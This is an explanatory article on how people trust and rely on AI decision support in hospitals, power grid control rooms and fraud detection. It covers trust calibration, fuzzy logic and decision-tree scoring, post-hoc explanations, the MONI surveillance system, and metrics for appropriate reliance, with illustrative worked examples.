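# Trust in Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Health Care, Power Grid Operation and Fraud Detection

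## What these systems are and what trusting them means

An intelligent decision support system (IDSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to advise a person who makes the final decision. A hospital may use one that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a nurse when the estimate passes a set level. In a power grid control room, an IDSS can propose how to keep the network within its limits if a line fails. Banks use such systems to give each card payment a fraud score and send suspicious ones to an analyst. The score, alert or proposed action is the system's recommendation, which the person may follow, change or ignore.

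Any benefit from the software depends on that choice, because even an accurate model does no good if people ignore it. Most of the harm from a flawed model also comes from people following its errors. Researchers usually discuss the choice as a question of trust. In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either a feeling about a machine or the act of depending on one, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating the two as the same.

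### From management information systems to language models

A decision support system does not have to use artificial intelligence. It combines stored data, a model for analyzing the data and an on-screen interface for querying both. A spreadsheet that projects sales at several prices would qualify.

The idea of a decision support system took shape in business schools. Computers had been spreading rapidly through industrial firms for fifteen years when Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) published *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, which sorts decisions by how much structure they have. A computer can carry out a decision for which the firm can write down a complete procedure, such as routine stock control. Where part of the decision can't be written down this way, Gorry and Scott Morton saw room for a "decision support system", which does the calculable part and leaves the judgement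 to the manager.

Clyde Holsapple used the phrase "intelligent decision support system" a few years later, in a 1977 doctoral thesis at Purdue University, and he and his colleague Andrew Whinston usually get the credit for it. "Intelligent" means that the system uses AI techniques to turn facts into advice, which an ordinary system leaves to its user. The distinction is loose, and many commercial products are hard to classify.

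Most early systems were expert systems, programs in which engineers write a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, chained several hundred of these rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection and propose antibiotics. A doctor could ask to see the rules behind a conclusion. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Expert systems do well on cases their rules cover but can do badly on new kinds of cases.

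Learned models take their knowledge from past cases instead of from specialists. Developers supply cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm fits a decision tree or a neural network to them. Nobody has to extract rules from a specialist, but the model's rules can't simply be read, especially in a neural network, because nobody wrote them. Fuzzy logic, which lets a rule apply to a degree, is closer to expert systems than to learned models.

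Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply, are the newest of these systems. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, note that organisations increasingly use them in decisions, including medical triage and hiring. A language model's recommendations can be harder to check than a sepsis score, which its designers can compare with records of which patients developed sepsis. A manager who asks a language model which of two strategies to adopt may have no record of right answers to compare the reply with.

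### How a recommendation becomes a decision

In the sepsis example, the hospital's record system passes temperature, heart rate and laboratory results to the model. The model turns them into a number, say 0.7, and a rule triggers an alert on the nurse's screen if the number is above a threshold. The nurse then looks at the patient and perhaps considers things the model has no data on, such as how the patient looked an hour ago. She may accept the recommendation by calling a physician at once, change it by ordering one more test first, or dismiss the alert. The patient's course may later show whether the alert and her response were correct.

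People choose the threshold, and a hospital that lowers it gets more alerts from the same model, including more false ones. The absence of an alert also influences a nurse who has come to expect warnings about sick patients, because she takes it as a sign that all is well.

*Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), lists four kinds of work that automation can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. An IDSS can gather and analyse information and propose a decision, but a person makes the final decision and starts the action. A fully automated system, such as a controller that runs a pump, does all four without a person.

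An advisory system ought to be easier to learn about than an automatic controller, as long as its user eventually hears how the case turned out. A nurse can ignore an alert and still see later whether it was right. But an operator who has switched a pump to manual control learns nothing more about the automatic controller, because it is no longer running the pump. Lee and See suggest this as one reason why trust in a controller does not fully recover after the controller improves.

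### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude: someone who is vulnerable and unsure of the outcome feels that an agent will help her reach her goals. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust matters only when people have something at stake and can't effortlessly check every answer.

Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See argue against both, with the help of a standard chain from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They place trust at the second link and reliance at the last. Reliance is the observable act of letting a recommendation determine or change one's decision. The argument for keeping them apart is practical. Workload and self-confidence also affect what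 people do, and a researcher who defines trust as behaviour will put the effects of a busy shift down to trust. (Many later writers call trust a belief. That matters less than the line between either of these and the act.)

Trust and reliance do not always occur together. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts a tool and intends to use it but has no time to set it up before the emergency is over. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, note that a person may also think little of a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a fraud analyst whose employer shows her only the payments that a model has flagged depends on the model to find the right ones, whatever her opinion of it.

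Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it can serve the user's goals in the case at hand. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches this capability, overtrust when it exceeds it, and distrust when it falls short. Trust can match capability on average but not in particular cases, so they add two further measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. A clinician who trusts an excellent model and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A sepsis model might work well on general wards but poorly on patients just out of surgery, and a nurse whose trust has high specificity would trust it for the first group and doubt it for the second.

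Users can base their trust on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). New users often know only the purpose, because they have read what the tool is for but have not yet seen it work. Their trust can therefore begin as something close to faith, and may later be based on experience.

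### Following advice too much and too little

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the standard terms for two failures in people's behaviour towards automation, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped. They trace much disuse to false alarms, which become more likely when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is. They use a third term, abuse, for cases where managers and designers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people left operating it, which can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

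Both failures have happened in practice. When the navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Research on AI advice applies the same idea to single decisions. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct one. Raees and Papangelis describe appropriate reliance as requiring a person to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will usually do well, but her reliance is not appropriate in this sense because she has not judged which recommendations are correct. The terms for single decisions do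 not match the older ones exactly. A nurse who stops checking patients because the alerts have been good so far is already misusing the system, but she over-relies on it only when it is wrong about a patient.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, is a common cause of over-reliance. It includes failing to act because no alert came. Workload strongly affects such lapses. In experiments that Lee and See review, people caught almost all of an automated system's failures when watching it was their only task, but fewer when they had other duties and the system was highly reliable. Inexperience does not seem to explain the result, because researchers found the same pattern among experienced pilots. They also found it when faults were infrequent.

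It is less clear that these people were behaving unreasonably. Checking takes time, and Lee and See mention the counterargument that an operator who checks a reliable system only occasionally may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. Such a policy will let some errors through, but a missed failure doesn't show that a better policy was available, so studies that only count errors need careful interpretation.

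### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir, in a 2015 review of experiments on trust in automation, sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, summarise the scheme for power grid operators. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on current circumstances. Learned trust is the person's evaluation of a particular system, based on past experience and the present interaction.

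A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people worse at noticing when automation fails. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system does.

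How people compare a machine's ability with their own depends on the situation. When a car navigation aid made errors, drivers in a city they knew lost more trust in it than drivers in an unfamiliar city did. People can also misjudge the comparison. In another study, they had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system that matched their performance exactly because it copied it.

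Learned trust changes slowly. Lee and Moray had operators run a simulated plant and found that a fault lowered trust most when it occurred, and that its remaining effect faded over time. An equation of this form accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in the operators' reliance. If a system starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust it less than its later record justifies.

### Three settings

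Health care, grid operation and fraud detection give people very different chances to build learned trust. The table describes typical cases.

| | Health care | Power grid operation | Fraud detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Physician or nurse | Control room operator | Analyst at a bank or payment firm; official at a benefits agency |
| Time to decide | Minutes in an emergency, days for some diagnoses | Seconds or minutes after a fault, longer when preparing for one | Often minutes for a payment, days or weeks for a benefit claim |
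| Cost of following wrong advice | Needless tests or treatment; less attention for other patients | Needless switching, or an action that adds to the strain | A refused payment for an honest customer; lost income for an honest claimant |
| Cost of rejecting right advice | Late treatment, in the worst case death | Overloaded equipment, in the worst case a blackout | Stolen money |
| When the person learns whether the advice was right | Hours to months later, often without certainty | Within minutes after a real fault; perhaps never for a fault that does not occur | Weeks later, when a cardholder disputes a charge; often never for a blocked payment or an unexamined claim |

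Learned trust depends on seeing outcomes, and the last row shows that these are available only unevenly. Grid operators seem best placed, since their instruments soon show whether an action has brought the network back within its limits. But much of their work is contingency analysis, in which they ask what would happen if any single piece of equipment failed and plan for it, and most of those failures never happen. Wenskovitch and colleagues add that operators can deal with a possible failure in more than one way, so even researchers struggle to define the correct preventive action.

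In hospitals and banks, acting on a recommendation can make it impossible to tell whether the recommendation was right. Suppose a physician gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers. Either the alert was right and the drugs worked, or the patient never had sepsis. Likewise, an analyst who blocks a payment may never find out whether a thief or the cardholder was making it. Customers tend to complain about fraud that she let through, but an honest customer whose payment she blocked may just use another card. She therefore has reason to block more payments, and little chance to notice if the model is often wrong.

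When outcomes are missing, people base their trust on other things, such as a system's reputation or whether it agrees with them. In a study that Lee and See cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms had occurred, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. Raees and Papangelis observe that a person may place high trust in a system simply because it aligns with them, without having assessed its advice. People who ignore a system they distrust may also see too little of its work to change their minds.

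Vardi and Sedoc try to assess a language model's recommendations without using outcomes. Their "reliance certificate" grades a single recommendation by how well it holds up when the question changes. They repeat the same request, then reorder or reword the options, then make the situation more specific, and then try a broader or related one. A recommendation that changes at either of the first two stages gets the lowest grade, and one that stays the same throughout gets the highest. Across seven models, recommendations with higher grades also had greater agreement among independent human judges, and this relationship was significant for six of the models. The grade can inform a user before they act, but it does not replace a record of results, because a model can repeat the same mistake under every wording and human judges can share it.

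## How fuzzy logic, decision trees and neural networks produce a recommendation

In this section's example, a hospital wants software to score a patient's risk of sepsis from a temperature of 38.4 °C and a pulse of 105 beats per minute. A fuzzy system, a decision tree and a neural network can each turn these two readings into a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it differently, so they differ in what a nurse can inspect when she doubts the number. The patient is fictional, and the figures in the worked examples are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic short, and have no clinical authority. A real sepsis model would use many more inputs.

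### Fuzzy logic

A rule in an ordinary expert system needs a cut-off. If "high temperature" starts at 38.5 °C, the program treats a patient at 38.4 °C exactly like one at 36.8 °C. Fuzzy logic, which grew out of a 1965 paper by Lotfi Zadeh, lets a statement be true to a degree between 0 and 1, which a membership function assigns. In this example, the degree for "high temperature" is 0 up to 37.5 °C and rises linearly to 1 at 39 °C, so a reading of 38.4 °C gets (38.4 − 37.5) / 1.5 = 0.6. The degree for "fast pulse" rises linearly from 0 at 90 beats per minute to 1 at 120, so a pulse of 105 gets 0.5.

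These degrees then go into if-then rules. The designer writes the rules and also, as *A Boolean Consistent Fuzzy Inference System for Diagnosing Diseases* explains, chooses mathematical functions to stand for "and", "or" and "not". A common choice is the smaller of the two degrees for "and", and one minus the degree for "not". Suppose the system has two rules:

- If the temperature is high and the pulse is fast, the risk is 0.9.
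- If the temperature is not high, the risk is 0.1.

The first rule applies ("fires", in the jargon) with a strength of 0.5, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5. The second fires at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The system then averages the two risks, weighting each by the strength of its rule:

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.49 / 0.9 ≈ 0.54

A nurse who doubts the score of 0.54 can look up both rules and see how strongly each one fired. If a physician thinks a temperature should count as fully high below 39 °C, an engineer can lower the threshold. But 0.54 is not a probability in the usual sense, because it does not come from counting how many similar patients had sepsis. It also depends on design choices that have no single right answer. For example, some designers multiply the degrees for "and" instead of taking the smaller one, in which case the first rule fires at 0.3 and the score drops to 0.44.

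The membership functions are another such choice. *Machine Learning and Antibiotic Management* describes an early-warning system for which experts reviewed the ranges for temperature, heart rate and other vital signs. It contrasts this system with a statistical method that sets the ranges from data.

The two-rule system also cannot score some patients. For a patient with a temperature of 39.2 °C and a pulse of 85, the temperature is fully high and the pulse is not fast at all, so both rules fire at 0 and the system has nothing to average. Somebody has to notice this gap and write a third rule. Filling such gaps makes rule bases grow quickly. With three levels for each input (low, normal and high), covering every combination takes 9 rules for two inputs and 729 for six. Anyone on the ward could still read any one of the 729 rules, but nobody will read them all, and because several fire at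 once for any one patient, a single rule no longer explains the score.

### Infection surveillance at Vienna General Hospital

Vienna General Hospital has routinely used fuzzy logic for years in MONI ("monitoring of nosocomial infections"), a system that looks for infections patients acquire in intensive care. Medexter, the company that programs the software, dates an earlier version to July 2007 in its notice *Monitoring of Hospital-Acquired Infections in ICUs, Vienna General Hospital*. By 2014 the system covered 14 intensive care units with 133 beds, according to *Healthcare-Associated Infection Surveillance and Bedside Alerts* (Adlassnig, Berger and colleagues, 2014). MONI loads laboratory results, vital signs and administrative data every day, without staff entering anything extra. It works upwards in layers, from single measurements to concepts such as "fever" and then to the definition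 of an infection.

MONI's handling of C-reactive protein, a substance that rises in the blood during inflammation, shows where fuzzy logic helps. Hospitals compare their infection counts, so each patient must either be a case or not, and the surveillance rules for newborns use a sharp limit of 2 mg/dl. Doctors at the bedside want to know about an infection that is only beginning, so for alerts the degree of "increased C-reactive protein" rises gradually between 1.5 and 2 mg/dl. The alert definition is not always more sensitive, however. High blood sugar starts at 140 mg/dl for surveillance, but for alerts its degree rises between 200 and 300 mg/dl, so a baby with a reading of 195 has high blood sugar only under the surveillance definition.

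The screen displays these degrees as percentages. In one example from Adlassnig and colleagues, a blood gas value of −9.8, on a slope that runs from −7 to −10, appears as 93%. A hurried reader could mistake this for a 93% probability, but it means only that the value fits the description "decreased" to a degree of 0.93.

Blacky, Mandl and colleagues (2011), in *Fully Automated Surveillance of Healthcare-Associated Infections with MONI-ICU*, compared MONI with trained staff who reviewed the charts of 99 admissions. MONI found 28 of the 31 infections and raised no false alarms in the other 68 cases. The staff needed 82.5 hours, while using MONI and carefully reviewing its results took 12.5 hours. The evaluators had built the system, and Medexter planned to sell it. Sixty-eight cases are also too few to show that false alarms never happen, since a true rate of about 4% could still produce none.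 A later summary by Koller, Adlassnig and colleagues (2014), in *Plea for Use of Intelligent Information and Communication Technologies in Infection Surveillance*, reports that the system detected 87% of infections and correctly cleared 99% of the other cases, slightly lower than the 2011 figures.

These results are for counting infections, where the rules only have to reproduce existing official definitions. The bedside alerts were still under clinical evaluation in 2014, so the figures do not measure how physicians respond to them.

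de Bruin, Blacky and colleagues (2013), in *Validation of Fuzzy Sets in an Automated Detection System*, checked the rules themselves against a year of data, 24,487 patient days in all. They picked out the 501 days on which a patient partly met the definition of one kind of catheter infection, and asked whether each fuzzy concept was more often in its intermediate range on those days than in general. C-reactive protein was, with 77% against 24%. Low blood pressure was not (68% against 65%), and de Bruin and colleagues concluded that its rule was too unspecific. The rule had been open to inspection all along. Its fault only came to light when somebody ran it on thousands of patient days and counted.

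*Transforming critical care*, a review of technology in intensive care, calls the idea of a "borderline infection" vague. It also lists possible false positives and incomplete testing in real-time use among the method's weaknesses. The hospital was still using MONI in 2024, but *Infection Control Through Clinical Pipelines Built with Arden Syntax MLM Building Blocks* (2024), by Hauptfeld, Rappelsberger and Adlassnig, judged that the system needed clinical and technical revision.

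Medexter advertises "full transparency" in its *Moni* brochure, saying users can click on any result and trace it to the raw measurements. Koller and colleagues are less optimistic about how much this helps with clinicians. In their experience, clinicians' scepticism and unwillingness to work through complex rule-based decisions can make even a powerful tool useless.

### Decision trees

A decision tree gets its rules from past cases. Suppose the hospital has records of 100 earlier patients, 20 of whom had sepsis. The table shows how many patients in each group had sepsis.

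| | Pulse 100 or below | Pulse above 100 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 38 °C or below | 2 of 40 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 60 |
| Temperature above 38 °C | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 40 |
| Both | 8 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 20 of 100 |

The algorithm searches for the yes-or-no test that best separates septic patients from the rest. A common measure is Gini impurity, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) for a group with a share *p* of septic patients. It is 0 when all patients in the group have the same diagnosis and 0.5 when they are evenly split. The full set of 100 patients has an impurity of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

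A split at 38 °C produces a group of 60 with 3 septic patients (impurity 0.095) and a group of 40 with 17 (impurity 0.489). The average impurity, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.489, or about 0.25. A split at a pulse of 100 would only lower the impurity to 0.31, so the temperature split is better. The algorithm tries every cut-off on every input, keeps the split with the lowest weighted impurity, and repeats this within each new group until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum group size.

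If the tree stops after this one split, the patient with 38.4 °C ends up in the group of 40. The score is the share of septic patients in this final group, or leaf, which is 17 of 40, or 0.425. The nurse can see the whole basis for the score, which is that the patient's temperature is above 38 °C and 17 of the last 40 such patients had sepsis. This is easier to challenge than a degree of membership because, with real patients, it would be a count of actual outcomes.

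If the tree splits the feverish group once more, at a pulse of 100, the patient moves to a leaf where 11 of 20 patients are septic. The score jumps to 0.55, though nothing about the patient has changed. The new leaf matches the patient more closely, but it contains half as many people, so a single different diagnosis would change its score by 0.05. Each further split makes the match closer and the group smaller. A path of a dozen conditions may end in a leaf with four patients, where the score largely reflects chance patterns in the data, and few users will follow a path that long to its end.

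A decision tree can also mislead users when its inputs are correlated. Fever tends to speed up the pulse, so temperature and pulse readings carry some of the same information. When two inputs overlap heavily, a slightly different set of records can make the algorithm split on one and never use the other. A user may then conclude that the missing input has nothing to do with sepsis, which doesn't follow.

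### Random forests and boosted trees

Developers often deal with the instability of single trees by combining many. A random forest grows perhaps several hundred trees, each from a random resample of the records, and considers only a few randomly selected inputs at each split. The trees make different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels part of the error. Boosting instead grows small trees in sequence. If the trees so far give a score of 0.425 to a patient who did have sepsis, the score is 0.575 short of the correct value of 1, and the algorithm trains the next tree to predict shortfalls of this kind. It adds a fraction of that tree's prediction to the running total, then grows another tree.

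The nurse can no longer see the reason for the score. In a forest of 300 trees, the patient follows 300 paths with different cut-offs, and some of those paths may ignore temperature altogether. The nurse could open any one tree, but it would explain only a three-hundredth of the answer. A single tree from a boosted model is even less useful, because it only corrects the trees before it. Software can rank the inputs by how much they lower impurity across all the trees, but that ranking describes the model in general and doesn't explain this patient's score.

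The gain in accuracy from combining trees varies. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) trained several models on public records of card payments, 3.49% of which were fraudulent. They reported the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly picked fraud above a randomly picked honest payment (guessing gets 0.5). Boosted trees reached 0.709, a single decision tree 0.706 and a random forest 0.688. Both ensembles had somewhat higher F1-scores, which balance missed frauds against false alarms, than the single tree (0.789 and 0.769 against 0.752). Using a single tree therefore lost little accuracy here, although a tree is only readable if it is small. A readable model can also perform poorly, as logistic regression, the simplest to interpret, had an AUC of only 0.533.

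### Neural networks

The basic part of a neural network is a unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Suppose a unit receives the two readings on the same 0-to-1 scales as before, 0.6 for temperature and 0.5 for pulse, and has weights of 2 and 2 and a bias of −2. The sum is

2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.2

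The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z to a score between 0 and 1. When z is 0.2, the score is 0.55.

A single logistic unit is logistic regression, and a person can read from it that both inputs raise the score by equal amounts. A network arranges many units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. The nonlinear function lets the network represent patterns such as a fast pulse that matters only in a feverish patient. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

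The weights come from training rather than from developers' choices. Training starts with random values and adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on known cases. If the patient turned out to have sepsis, the right answer was 1 and the score fell short by 0.45. Each weight of the logistic unit then rises by the shortfall times its input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 2.027 and 2.023 and the bias −1.955, and the same patient would now score 0.57. Training repeats this over many patients, usually many times. For the inner layers, an algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to the error.

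A trained neural network gives its user only a score. Psychoula and colleagues used a small network with three inner layers of 50 units each. With 24 inputs, a network of that shape has 6,401 weights and biases. An analyst can print them all, but no single one represents "fever" or "stolen card".

Even the two weights of the single unit can be misleading if the inputs are correlated. If the scaled temperature and pulse had been identical in every training record, weights of 2 and 2 would fit the data exactly as well as weights of 4 and 0. With 4 and 0, the model would appear to ignore the pulse, but it would give patients like those in the records the same scores as with 2 and 2.

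The fuzzy system's 0.54 and the logistic unit's 0.55 are close only because of the numbers invented for the example. The fuzzy system's result blends figures that an expert wrote down, while the logistic unit's is an estimate fitted to outcomes. An alert could show either to the nurse as "risk 55%", and she could not tell which kind of number it was.

### Explaining a score after the fact

If a model is too complicated for people to follow, a second program can explain its output afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation, and it usually lists the inputs that affected the score most. The two best-known methods, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), can both work using only the model's inputs and outputs, without access to its internals.

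LIME makes many altered copies of the case, changing the temperature to 38.1 °C in one, for example, and the pulse to 112 in another, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which copies close to the original count for more. The weights of that sum are the explanation, which approximates the model for cases similar to this patient's and may be quite wrong for another patient.

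SHAP borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are the inputs, and the earnings are the gap between this patient's score and the average score. The two-split tree from above, which gives the patient 0.55, makes a convenient example:

- With neither input known, the best guess is the average score for all 100 patients, 0.20.
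- With only the temperature known to be above 38 °C, it is 0.425.
- With only the pulse known to be above 100, it is 0.30.
- With both known, it is 0.55.

If temperature comes first, it adds 0.225 and pulse then adds 0.125. In the other order pulse adds 0.10 and temperature 0.25. The order is arbitrary, so the Shapley value takes the average over both:

- temperature: (0.225 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.2375
- pulse: (0.10 + 0.125) / 2 = 0.1125

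Together they add up to 0.35, the difference between 0.20 and 0.55. With 24 inputs there are nearly 17 million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so software generally has to approximate.

The result depends on whom the patient is compared with. If the comparison is only with the 40 feverish patients, whose average score is already 0.425, temperature contributes nothing and pulse contributes 0.125. Both explanations are correct, even though the patient, tree and score are the same. Psychoula and colleagues saw this effect in the fraud data when they switched the comparison set from honest to fraudulent payments, and they found no obvious reference point for fraud. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for a decision tree or logistic regression but shifted more for random forests, boosted trees and the neural network.

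Correlated inputs cause problems here too. When the pulse is treated as unknown, much SHAP software draws pulses from the whole comparison set, regardless of the patient's temperature. In the example, this changes the contributions only slightly, to 0.25 and 0.10, because the two inputs are only weakly related. If they were closely related, the software would run the model on combinations that hardly ever occur in patients, and there would be no reason to trust the model's output for them.

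Explanations also take time to compute. On the fraud data, one SHAP explanation of the boosted trees took two minutes with a comparison set of 600 payments, while LIME took about five seconds. But LIME's approximations often differed widely from the model's own predictions, which Psychoula and colleagues attributed to the many inputs that were categories rather than quantities.

Even a perfect explanation of this sort describes the model without giving evidence that the model is right. If a faulty thermometer had produced the reading of 38.4 °C, SHAP would still assign temperature a contribution of 0.2375, and the contributions would still add up. They would also add up for a model trained on records that contained the wrong diagnoses. A large contribution from temperature shows only that the score depends on temperature, not that fever causes sepsis.

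### Whether readable models earn better reliance

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that when much is at stake, people should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. Designers restrict the form of an interpretable model so that a person can follow it. What counts as interpretable varies by field, and for tables of data it often means using few inputs.

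Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. Her own evidence comes from a project that used records going back to the 1890s to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about its origin, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

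She also argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, one could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user can't tell which ones. Even when its output matches the model's, it may rely on different factors. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race, which the model never used.

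*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports results that bear on this dispute. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, and a readable model, which adds up one curve per input, had 0.900. A predictor built purely from the black box's SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The readable model was therefore slightly less accurate than the black box, and the explanations conveyed nearly as much about the task as the readable model did. The paper concedes that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could score well for the wrong reasons, so these results don't resolve Rudin's main complaint.

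Rudin's most relevant argument about reliance concerns knowledge the model lacks. A nurse may know that a patient's pulse is high because he has just climbed the stairs. If she can see how much the pulse adds to the score, she can discount it, but with a black box she has to guess how much to adjust. The idea that seeing inside a tool helps people rely on it in the right cases is popular well beyond medicine. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, make the same claim about risk tools for grid operators, but they did not test it.

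Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 lay people who estimated apartment prices. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants judged New York apartments in five groups. One group saw a pricing formula with two inputs, one saw a formula with eight, two saw only the prediction, and one had no model. Everyone who had a model saw the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation.

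People who saw the two-input formula understood it well enough to guess the model's predictions better than any other group. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, even though following it would have made them more accurate. They said they were slightly more confident in it, a small example of why researchers should not treat stated trust as reliance.

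The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom without adjusting for this combination, so its prediction was far too high. As in the stairs example, the participants could see something that the model left out. Yet those who could read the formula corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national norm, produced the same result.

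The experiment undermines the assumption that people who can read a model will overrule it at the right moment, but it does not refute Rudin. The participants were paid a flat fee to price apartments they would never buy, and a nurse who works with the same score every day may learn to use its rules in a way that nobody learns in one sitting. The experiment also held the model fixed, so it could not measure the benefit that Rudin saw in New York, where reading the model led its builders to improve it.

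Post-hoc explanations are open to similar doubts. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support with images, participants on average rated a model as 17% less accurate when it came with highlighted image regions than with written explanations, although the accuracy was the same by design. People generally did worse with misleading explanations than with none, but when text and highlighting together pointed to the right things, accuracy rose by 4.3%.

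Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the people who saw the formula missed the strange apartment because they had too much to look at. Two further experiments support this. When participants wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model, those with the readable versions were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. When the screen included a note about an apartment's unusual layout, the disadvantage of the readable models essentially disappeared.

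## How researchers measure whether people rely on advice correctly

In the apartment experiments, the researchers knew that the model's price for the unusual apartment was far too high, so anyone whose estimate stayed close to it was relying on the model wrongly. Reliance is harder to judge in everyday work, because a fraud analyst who agrees with the system about a payment may have followed it or reached the same verdict independently.

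### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest measure of reliance is how often a person's final decision matches the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported this measure, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure takes into account whether the advice was right. A person who approves everything without looking at the cases gets perfect agreement, and their decisions will mostly be correct if the system is usually right.

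Measures that account for whether the advice was correct can still mislead. Some researchers measure appropriate reliance as the share of decisions in which a person follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. If the system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise that share. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they affected how often people followed the advice about equally whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

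### Recording the person's own answer first

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use a two-stage design to avoid this problem. The person decides alone, sees the advice, and then decides again. Psychologists had long used the same procedure to study how people take advice from each other.

Cases where the first answer already matches the advice drop out, because the advice only confirmed what the person thought. Schemmer and colleagues calculate two measures from the others:

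- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share that the person ends up getting right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share that the person still gets right at the end.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to switch to the system's advice would score 1 on each. Researchers need both measures because a change to the system can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations with examples lowered relative self-reliance, but they also led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only listed important features.

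### A worked example

Suppose a fraud analyst classifies 100 payments as fraudulent or honest, once before seeing the system's verdict and once after.

| First judgement and advice | Payments | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 65 | 65 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Only the advice right | 20 | 12 |
| Only the analyst right | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6 and her relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. She would get 65 + 10 = 75 payments right on her own, the system would get 65 + 20 = 85, and together they get 81. If she switched exactly when she should, they would get 95, missing only the five payments that both misjudged.

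The advice has helped her, but the bank would have got four more payments right by using the system alone. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for a pair to beat the system. What the person rescues from wrong advice must exceed what she loses by rejecting right advice:

relative self-reliance × 10 > (1 − relative AI reliance) × 20

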